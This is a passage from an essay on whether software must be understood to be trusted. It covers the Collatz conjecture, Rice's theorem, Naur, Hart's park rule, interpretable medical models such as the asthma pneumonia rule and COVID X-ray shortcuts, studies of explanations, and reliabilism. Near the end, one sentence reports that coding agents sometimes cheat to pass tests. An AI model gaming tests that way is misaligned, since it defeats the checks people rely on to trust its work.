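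The Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937, is that the program reaches 1 from every start. Nobody has proved or disproved it. *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes* (Petojević and Tamura, 2026) lists many partial results, including Terence Tao's proof that almost every start eventually leads to a number below any limit that grows with the start, however slowly the limit grows. In September 2026 Lech Mazur published a computer-checked proof on ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. The number 27 is not one of them, because it takes more than the 34 steps this formula allows. None of these results rules out a start that loops without reaching 1 or grows forever.

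*An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* (Angeltveit, 2026) reports that computers have also checked every start below 2^71, or about 2.4 × 10^21 numbers, without having to run the program from each one. When Angeltveit checked all the starts below 2^40 with a new method, the computer ran fewer than one in a thousand of them, and rules like the one for 4a + 1 covered the rest. This is good evidence for Bau's third premise, since a few rules that a person can follow replaced more than a trillion tests.

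Reading the program also helps with inputs its author never considered. If someone enters −5, the program goes to −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5, and repeats this loop forever. A reader who thought to ask about negative numbers could find the loop by hand, while more tests on positive numbers would never reveal it.

Creel's distinction between knowing the algorithm and knowing how the code carries it out matters even for a program this small. In the programming language Java, the usual type of whole number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A Collatz program that uses this type works for every starting number up to 113,382. From 113,383, the numbers should climb as high as 2,482,111,348. That is too large, so Java continues with a negative number without warning, and the two instructions then produce only more negative numbers. A mathematician who knew everything about the algorithm could easily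 miss this error.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single method can correctly answer such questions for every possible program. Rice's theorem applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as always stopping or never giving a negative answer. It does not cover properties of how a program's text is written.

Meyer illustrates the reasoning with a squaring function. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program squares the number it receives. To find out whether another program ever stops, someone could write a new program that runs that one, ignores its result, and then squares the number. The new program squares the number exactly when the other program stops, so the tool's answer would show whether it does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so such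 a tool cannot exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still know what some programs will do. For example, a proof that a particular leap-year program is right for every year takes only a few lines. Mathematicians haven't answered the Collatz question, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that it has no answer. A tool can still be useful if it sometimes answers "don't know" or accepts only programs written in a restricted style that is easier to check.

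The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In principle, one could check every state of a real machine, but there are usually too many for this to be practical.

More importantly for Bau's argument, programmers can choose what to write, while mathematicians studying Collatz have to work with the problem as it is. If nobody can tell whether a payroll program will ever finish, the company can ask for a different one.

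### Predicting as the test

A person can thus read a program's rules without anticipating its behaviour. The investors in the DAO, a fund that ran on public code, could all have read its rules in 2016, but an attacker used those rules to take money in a way most of them had not foreseen. Bau's argument depends on people anticipating what a program will do, and being able to read the code matters only if it helps them do so.

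A reasonable test of understanding is to describe new cases to a person, ask what the program will do in each, and then run it. The person must not run a copy of the program first or trace every step by hand, or anyone with enough patience would pass. Some of the cases must also be unlike those in the program's record, because a person can often predict familiar cases from the record alone. Creel mentions Ray Fair's model of American elections, in which the party in power wins if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, but it doesn't explain why voters behave this way, so it gives little idea of when they might stop.

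People can pass this test to different degrees. A reader of the Collatz program passes for 2^1000 but fails for 27. Coarse predictions are often enough. A finance director may not care exactly how a payroll program rounds pennies, as long as she can tell that it will never pay anyone twice. "I don't know" is also a useful answer, because it identifies cases to test further or avoid. Some people will pass without reading any code, probably including many experienced spreadsheet users. A person who repairs software needs to understand more, because they have to find the line that caused the fault.

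### What the documents leave out

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important knowledge about a program was in its programmers' heads. His paper *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can carry out. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and long written discussions of the design. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, although it already had facilities for what they wanted and the documents discussed these at length. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions.

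Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that all sorts of additions had made it ineffective.

Naur said group B lacked a "theory" of the program, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, someone with a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the piece is the way it is, and how to change it when the world changes. In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone.

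That seems too strong for the evidence, which consists of the compiler and one industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Naur also set a harder task than Bau does. Group B had to decide how to change the compiler, and they could presumably have predicted what it would do with most programs in the old language. But his reason for thinking that a theory can't be written down is a problem for Bau. To fit a new demand into an old program, a programmer has to see which existing feature it resembles. Naur held that no list of criteria can capture this kind of resemblance, just as none can capture what makes two faces or two wines alike. (Software that recognises faces doesn't refute him, because its makers succeeded by giving up on written criteria and training networks on examples.)

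### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had raised a similar difficulty about laws. In 1958 he imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general rules have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this their open texture. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. For example, they may ban vehicles to keep a park quiet without having decided whether quiet matters more than a child's fun in an electric toy car.

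Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core was less clear than Hart supposed. Suppose some residents want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to cover it.

This complicates Bau's comparison between rules for code and case law, because in law a person makes the decision. If an ambulance arrives, a park keeper can think about what the rule is for and open the gate. Suppose an automatic gate replaces the keeper and stays shut for anything over 200 kilograms. It will keep the ambulance out and let in a teenager on a fast electric scooter. Anyone who knows the gate's rule can predict both results, because the rule has no doubtful cases. Only the specification, "no vehicles", is unclear. People can therefore use an old rule to predict what a machine will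 do in a new case and still not know what it should do.

Still, people who know a rule can at least see what it leaves out. The gate's rule mentions only weight, so a reader can see that it makes no exception for emergencies and ask for an ambulance button before anyone in the park needs an ambulance. If no ambulance had come during testing, 3,000 correct openings would not have shown that the button was missing. Someone still has to think of ambulances, though, and a rule about 200 kilograms does little to suggest them. And if the gate used a neural network trained on photographs of vehicles, there might be no short rule to inspect.

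### Who has to understand

Because opacity depends on the person, a program can be opaque to everyone who uses it even if its author understands it. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them. For Bau's purposes it has to mean the second, which raises the question of which humans' situation matters.

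Bau doesn't require every user to understand a program's rules, and it would be unreasonable to do so. Hardly anyone who takes a lift could predict what its controller will do in a power cut. Publishing the code doesn't turn users into experts. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it.

One expert may be enough for a small program, provided the expert is still around when something unexpected happens. For a large system, there may be nobody who could pass the prediction test for the whole. Different people understand the processor, the programming language and the application, and mistakes can arise between their areas of expertise. Creel gives the example of a programmer who uses one of Python's ready-made functions for integration, a standard calculation. The function may accept the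 data and return a number without doing the calculation the programmer expects. The result is then wrong even though the programmer understands their own code and the people who wrote the function understand theirs. A team of experts therefore needs somebody to predict what the whole system will do and check those predictions.

Science relies on a community of experts who review each other's work so that other people can accept their word. But Hinsen reports that almost no scientific software gets a thorough independent review, and that researchers have no established procedure for one. Reviewers can check a short script written for a single paper along with the paper, and a very widely used library has enough users to justify a large review effort. Much of the software that particular fields depend on is too big for one reviewer to assess in one sitting and has too few users to justify an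 audit. Hinsen also warns that if a whole field adopts the same package, there may be nobody left to criticise it from outside.

A passenger who accepts an engineer's word about an aircraft still does not understand its software. She is trusting the engineer instead of the program, and she needs some reason to think that the engineer understands it. The prediction test can help because an outsider can check the engineer's predictions without being able to read code. For example, a parks committee could ask its engineer what the gate will do with an ambulance and a large pony, write down the answers, and then test them at the gate.

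## Do people who can see the rules catch more errors?

Bau's third premise requires people who see the rules both to predict what the software will do and to notice when the result will be bad. An engineer could correctly predict that the park gate will stay shut for an ambulance and see nothing wrong with that. Whether people notice such problems is an empirical question, and the answer seems to depend on who is looking and when.

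### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large medical project trained several kinds of model to estimate the chance that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another model was a list of readable if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

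*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for people with pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster. The models had information about each patient's history, examination, blood tests and X-ray, but not about the care that followed.

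Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5% die with intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. If asthmatics routinely receive intensive care, the records will show a 5% death rate for them. The researchers tested their models on patients they had held back from training, but these patients came from the same hospitals, and the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics will therefore do better on the test than one that predicts 20%. Testing the models on more patients from the same hospitals would only have made the rule look more reliable.

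In use, the model would have made its prediction before treatment. It would have classified asthmatics as low-risk, doctors who followed it would have sent them home, and the 5% would have become 20% or worse, a distribution shift caused by the model itself.

The researchers knew ways to correct the neural network's treatment of asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They still decided not to use the network, because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, and the network would have recommended sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight. On one set of records it had an AUC of 0.77, against 0.86 for the network. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to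 a randomly chosen survivor, and guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression also treated asthma as protective, but a person could see that weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate score for each of 46 facts and for ten pairs of facts, and converts the total into a probability, p, of dying:

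ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b sets the average level of risk, each x is a fact such as the patient's age, and each f is a curve a doctor can look at. A total of −2.2 means a 10% chance of dying. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that total to −1.2 or higher and the chance of dying to at least 23%.

The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too. A person can remove any of these terms, or redraw its curve, without changing the others.

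Caruana believes that the old neural network had also learned about chest pain, and that the researchers missed this because the list of rules they read happened not to include it. They caught a dangerous error by reading one model's rules, but those rules were an incomplete guide to another model trained on the same records.

Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on what the model is for. An insurer predicting how many patients will die should keep it, because asthmatics do die less often under current care. People could recognize the danger only by considering how the hospital planned to use the model. They were also helped by how surprising the rule was, and might well have missed an equally harmful rule about an obscure blood test.

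### Letters on X-rays

Doctors can read the pneumonia model, but nobody can do that with a network that classifies X-rays, so people use tools that produce an explanation afterwards. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the network's output.

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they relied on. The 408 COVID images came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 images without COVID all came from one American hospital. A network could therefore tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the sources, even one unrelated to disease.

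DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from Spanish hospitals, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The AUC of networks trained on the Spanish images also fell, from 0.995 to 0.70, when the researchers tested them on the original images.

Ordinary testing had revealed the problem without an explanation, but the saliency maps suggested its cause. They often highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that technicians add to mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers checked this by swapping the letters between a COVID image and a healthy one. The network's estimated probability that the healthy patient had COVID rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size hardly ever had as large an effect.

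DeGrave and colleagues warn that tests at outside hospitals can miss such shortcuts. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at both new and familiar hospitals. If COVID is more common among men at both, a network that relies on sex will appear to have learned something about the disease.

The same problem appeared earlier in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, which describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. The network scored 0.931 on X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on X-rays from elsewhere. A method that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system scored 0.861.

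The COVID networks probably did little harm. DeGrave said in a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent". His co-author Joseph Janizek said that a network might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only when the researchers looked at many.

### When nobody knows what to look for

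DeGrave and colleagues suspected the data before they made any saliency maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when people have no such suspicion. The researchers deliberately trained faulty networks. For one, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to judge bone age by the tag. Other networks relied on stripes or a blurred background.

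If someone gave the faulty network an image with the tag, the saliency maps highlighted the tag. But an engineer who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to choose such an image, and the maps for ordinary images showed no clear sign of the fault. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that didn't use it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. Without an explanation, participants who knew about the possible faults and those who did not both gave the faulty networks a median rating of 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, those who did not know about the faults gave a median of 3. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough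 to reject a faulty network. One kind also lowered the rating of healthy networks to 3.

The median fell to 2 in only one condition, where participants knew about the faults and had a tool that measures how much a concept, such as stripes, affects the network's output. The user has to name the concept first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanation methods can reveal unknown faults, but it scores the methods themselves, and a person must still notice what they reveal. Tests can also find faults that are hard to see on an explanation map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. They could distinguish COVID images from others in a popular public collection by sharpness or contrast, but they found no such shortcuts in three collections compiled by medical professionals.

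### Models that are readable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when the stakes are high, people should use a readable model, like the pneumonia model, so that they don't need such explanations.

An explanation produced afterwards is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If it matched the opaque model perfectly, people could use it instead. So it must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case in ten, a user with a single case cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong for that case.

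An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different factors. American courts use a commercial product called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. With a readable model, people could check whether it used race, because the rules they read are the ones the computer applies.

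Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful facts such as a person's age. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin also thinks many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, but could see such an omission immediately in a list of three rules.

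Caruana and colleagues' results support her. Their readable pneumonia model scored 0.858, slightly better than two opaque methods that scored 0.846 and 0.849. Their readable model for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days scored 0.7833, against 0.7835 for the best opaque one. But this readable model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for experts to examine carefully. Doctors would mostly see the few terms that mattered most for a particular patient, so a mistake in a rarely used term could go unnoticed for a long time.

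In the 1990s, choosing a readable model meant accepting a score of 0.77 instead of 0.86, so the trade-off between readability and accuracy has sometimes been real. Rudin also accepts that deep networks have greatly improved accuracy for images, though she thinks their designers can make them partly readable without losing those gains. Her evidence gives little reason to expect that a short list of rules could replace a system that writes software.

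Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that readability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. A readable model may deserve less trust than an unreadable one that performs better. In Shen's view, trust depends on being able to run a model on any input and see how it behaves. A doctor could have found the asthma problem this way, by running the neural network on two patient records that differed only in whether the patient had asthma.

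But the doctor would have had to think of asthma. Shen accepts that readable models work better when people have not fully specified what they want. The pneumonia researchers were in that position. Until they saw the rule, they presumably had not specified that the model must not treat asthma as protective.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

A readable model gives people accurate information about its rules, but they may not use that information well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

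In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a model, and the rest had none. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Everyone with a model saw the same prediction for a given apartment. The two-fact formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

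People guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the simple formula guessed most accurately, so by this measure they understood the model best.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price estimate far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and more typical American prices, they got the same result.

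Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the strange layout. People who could see the formula had also just worked out the model's inflated price, and may have used it as a starting point for their own estimate. Those who could not see the formula apparently assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, and guessed that it would predict a lower price. That guess was wrong, but it may have helped them estimate the apartment's price more accurately.

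In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw the model. Seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the formula again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

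Transparency didn't make people better at catching errors in any of the four experiments, though it doesn't always make them worse. The participants were ordinary people paid a dollar or two for a short task, and estate agents might have done better.

### Explanations in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have mostly looked at explanations that accompany an AI system's answer to a single question. Such explanations seem to make people more willing to accept the answer, whether or not it is right.

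In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, the share of advice that people handled appropriately rose by 2 to 4 percentage points because they accepted more good advice, not because they caught more errors.

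*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for fact-checking. Earlier studies had found that fluent summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. The explanations in this experiment picked out relevant evidence and showed how it supported the system's verdict or its degree of certainty. People who saw them accepted wrong advice no more often than people who saw no explanation, but not significantly less often either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment with about 200 people, adds that participants found the explanations helpful. Some said the explanations had helped them spot errors, but the overall results show no such benefit.

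Experience with AI may affect whether explanations help people catch errors. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their own answer to the system's after reading an explanation. People without AI experience switched almost as often when the system was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience switched 36.9% of the time when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. But when the explanation was a bar chart, even the experienced group switched more often to wrong answers (59.0%) than to right ones (53.0%).

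*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes similar research in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also cites work in which explanations did help, by showing people where the model's reasoning differed from their own.

These studies are strong evidence against the idea that showing users an explanation will lead them to catch errors. They are less relevant to Bau's premise, because users saw a paragraph justifying one answer, not a rule for predicting a range of cases.

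### Before use and during use

The participants in these experiments were users looking at a single case and an answer on the screen. Bau asks for one competent person, who can study the rules before anyone uses the system.

Although the model's formula did not help their participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it themselves to predict which apartments the model would get wrong. They saw that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and realised that it would overprice a small apartment with too many of them. The data contained no such case, so they invented an apartment with three bathrooms. They note that predicting this failure would have been harder with an opaque model.

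The pneumonia and X-ray researchers were also auditing models before use. They had plenty of time and medical knowledge, and could test a suspicion by changing the model or editing an image. Technical skill alone is probably not enough to catch errors, since many participants who failed to reject the faulty networks in Adebayo and colleagues' study had trained models themselves.

The evidence that auditors benefit comes mainly from cases that researchers published because they had found something, so it doesn't show how often auditors read a model's rules and miss a serious fault. In this respect it is weaker than the evidence about users, which comes largely from controlled experiments.

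Users can benefit from an auditor's findings without seeing the rules. In the fourth apartment experiment, the warning about bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the formula. Anyone who had studied the formula beforehand could have written that warning.

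## Is a good record enough without understanding?

The physicians in Bau's essay trust a rigorous trial over any theory. They might ask why anyone should study a model's rules when a trial can show whether the model works.

Doctors have good reasons to trust trial results over theories, because plausible theories have often harmed patients. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, chest muscle and nearby lymph nodes, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to prevent the disease. They stopped early because the people taking the vitamins were getting cancer and dying more often than those who weren't. About half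 of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, after years of work by people who thought they knew why the drugs would help.

### Aspirin

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque software in medicine by comparing it to treatments that doctors use without knowing why they work. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* takes the opposite side, but treats London's argument as the best objection to its own position. Medicine is a less complete science than structural engineering, so such treatments are common. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and researchers still can't explain how lithium steadies people's moods. If patients can accept these drugs on the evidence, it seems inconsistent to refuse an accurate program because nobody understands how it works. Refusing it in favor of a simpler model that misses more disease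 would also leave more people untreated.

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and swelling. That gap is 72 years, so "nearly a century" is a slight exaggeration. For most of that time, the evidence that aspirin worked was weaker than a modern trial would provide, and consisted largely of people noticing that their headaches went away.

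The mechanism was still worth discovering. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so Vane's work helped explain why aspirin can cause ulcers and gave chemists a way to look for painkillers that wouldn't.

London doesn't think a good record in one task justifies using a program for another. He wants regulators to approve software for specific uses, as they do with drugs, and developers to test it against ordinary care on real patients. On this view, a good record at predicting deaths under current care would not have justified using the pneumonia model to decide who could go home. A trial of that decision would have exposed the problem with asthma. But at the invented death rates used earlier, 20% at home and 5% in intensive care, sending 100 asthmatics home would have caused about 15 extra deaths. The researchers found the problem without a trial, by reading one line.

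Drugs also differ from software in how well their results hold in new settings. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents London's argument alongside the reply that people often expect the results of a drug trial to hold for patients outside it, whereas a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. A model can respond to irrelevant details, such as the letters in the corner of an X-ray, in a way that a drug can't. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* suggests that a radiography machine is a better comparison than a pill. Only specialists may operate one, because it can fail in ways that someone must be able to control.

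A lot of medical software has never had the kind of trial that impresses physicians. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) note in *Stop comparing spells* that American regulators have cleared many devices based only on old records from a single site. Hospitals have widely adopted programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but these programs performed worse when researchers tested them on outside data. Bau's physician friends should be as suspicious of such programs as he is.

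### Reliable but opaque

London shows that people rely on things they don't understand. Durán and Formanek try to explain why this reliance can be justified. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, a scientist is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

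Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. That is much less certain if today's good cup came from a bad machine by luck. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know anything about pumps or boilers.

This is how Durán and Formanek think opacity and knowledge can coexist. A simulation is opaque because nobody can check all its steps, but checking the steps is only one way to justify believing the result. Evidence from outside the simulation can also show that it is reliable. They name four sources of such evidence:

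- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build different models of the same thing and see what they agree on. For example, one simulation of a flu epidemic in Italy represented individual people, while another divided the population into regions linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second put the share of people infected 5 to 10% higher.
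- A history of successes and failures with the techniques used to build the simulation.
- Expert knowledge of which assumptions to build in and what results to expect.

They consider verification and validation the strongest of these because both are based on mathematics. They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they think climate science has to rely more on experts' judgement because it has too little data for thorough validation.

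So computational reliabilism requires more than a good record. Somebody has to understand the equations to verify that the program solves them, and experts have to know enough about epidemics to recognise an absurd result. Nobody can follow the flu simulation's billions of steps, but its makers could say what it assumes about how people travel and infect each other. These assumptions are understandable rules in Bau's sense. A network that recognises dogs has no such equations to check it against. Durán's later *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the theory to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying their outputs by showing how they work inside. For a trained network, the justification then rests mostly on validation and past success.

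Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman, who holds that a belief can be justified even if the believer has no idea that the process behind it is reliable. They want scientists to have reasons for thinking that their methods of checking are reliable, and those reasons may need support in turn. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

### Running a program and reading it

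Shen claims that being free to run a system on any input is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. He calls this free use "black-box interaction" because it doesn't involve looking inside the system.

He argues that people trust a system to do something specific, such as classify X-rays from a certain hospital with few mistakes. He calls this a contract. Since the contract covers only behaviour, someone who can run the system on any input can find out whether it will meet the contract without knowing how it works. Doctors do trust electrocardiogram machines without understanding them. People with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust the device.

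Suppose a payroll program pays everybody correctly unless a payment's reference field contains one particular 128-bit string, in which case it sends the money to the programmer. A tester can run the program as often as they like, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible strings, and trying them all at a billion billion a second would take about 11 trillion years. Someone who can read code might find the instruction in an afternoon. In this case, being free to run the program isn't enough in practice, and someone has to read the code.

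The leap-year program is a counterexample to the claim that interaction is necessary, because reading its rules is enough to know what it will do.

Shen anticipates much of this. He says free interaction is sufficient in principle but may take enormous effort. He also says it is necessary for many real problems, though engineers can trust simple programs just from reading them. He is right that reading works less well as programs grow. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Even with Collatz's two instructions, the practical way to find out what happens to 27 is to run them.

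A more serious difficulty is that the contract may cover cases nobody can test yet, such as a hospital's patients next year. Shen accepts that people then have to infer how the system will behave from whatever related evidence they have, and he thinks looking inside the system can be especially useful for finding limitations. For example, researchers found that a network was recognising chocolate sauce partly by the spoons that often appeared in the photographs. People can therefore predict, without collecting new photographs, that it will probably miss chocolate sauce when there is no spoon. But Shen wants tests to show that a network will do well, because he doesn't think even dozens of reassuring discoveries about it would show that.

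That division of labour is reasonable and fairly close to Bau's position that rules should complement tests. Shen also assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input, so testers can repeat any case. This assumption fits an X-ray classifier better than a coding agent, whose input includes websites and files that other people keep changing.

### People are opaque too

If opacity were enough to rule out a decision-maker, it would rule out judges and doctors too. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold software to a standard that people don't meet. A lender who turns down a scruffy applicant may sincerely blame the applicant's income when the real reason was a bad first impression. A judge may decide what would be fair and only then look for a supporting precedent, and nobody can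 inspect the judge's brain to check. Zerilli and colleagues think software should give the kind of reasons people give each other, without a full account of its inner workings. An insurer's program could tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night.

They also doubt that people are good at spotting bad reasons. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the askers had five pages to copy, 60% of those in the queue agreed if given no reason, 93% if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% if given a real one. But when the askers had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. People apparently paid attention to the reason once the favour was big enough to matter, so the experiment is weak evidence about courts and committees.

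Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people demand more explanation from software than from humans because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people make decisions (reported in Young 2022).

Still, a double standard may be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is stable and similar from person to person. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments. Developers build AI systems from very different data, give them different goals and replace them quickly, so the hidden workings of one system may have little in common with those of the next. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

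People's shared background is most useful in situations nobody has tested. A loan officer who reads that a dentist earns £40 a year will suspect a typing error, even if the bank has no rule about dentists. Her manager can predict this because he would suspect the same thing. People have also had centuries to learn how other people go wrong. Banks require two signatures on large payments because employees sometimes steal, and airlines limit pilots' hours because tired people make mistakes. Nobody has had time to learn what precautions a network trained last month needs.

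A loan officer is also answerable for what she does. Her manager can ask how she would treat an applicant with an unusual income, tell her to do it differently, and dismiss her if she lies about it. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment because they have bad motives, and that machines don't. This was more convincing in 2019 than it is now. Coding agents sometimes cheat to pass tests, so software can work toward something other than what its users want, whether or not we call that a bad motive.

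The unreliability of people's stated reasons also matters less to Bau's argument than it seems, because he wants to anticipate what a system will do. People can often anticipate each other's actions even when the explanations they hear are wrong. The lender who misjudges his own motives will probably turn down the next scruffy applicant too, and a colleague who has watched him for a year could predict that.

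By the same reasoning, the case for a double standard could weaken with time. Hill allows that opaque AI might not differ from people in any relevant way if there were just one kind of it, it changed as slowly as people do, and we had watched it long enough to predict it.

### An excuse for not looking

Kroll thinks that calling software inscrutable concedes too much to its makers. Someone chose what the system was for, what data to use and when it was good enough to release, and they can explain those choices. Anyone with access can also study the system's inputs and outputs. An advertising company may not be able to say why one person saw a particular advert, but it measures the results closely enough to know that the system makes money. Aircraft are very complex, yet their makers guarantee that they are safe. In Kroll's view, when an organisation can't account for a system that affects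 people's lives, this usually reflects who has power over whom, or laziness. He calls releasing inadequate technology "malpractice".

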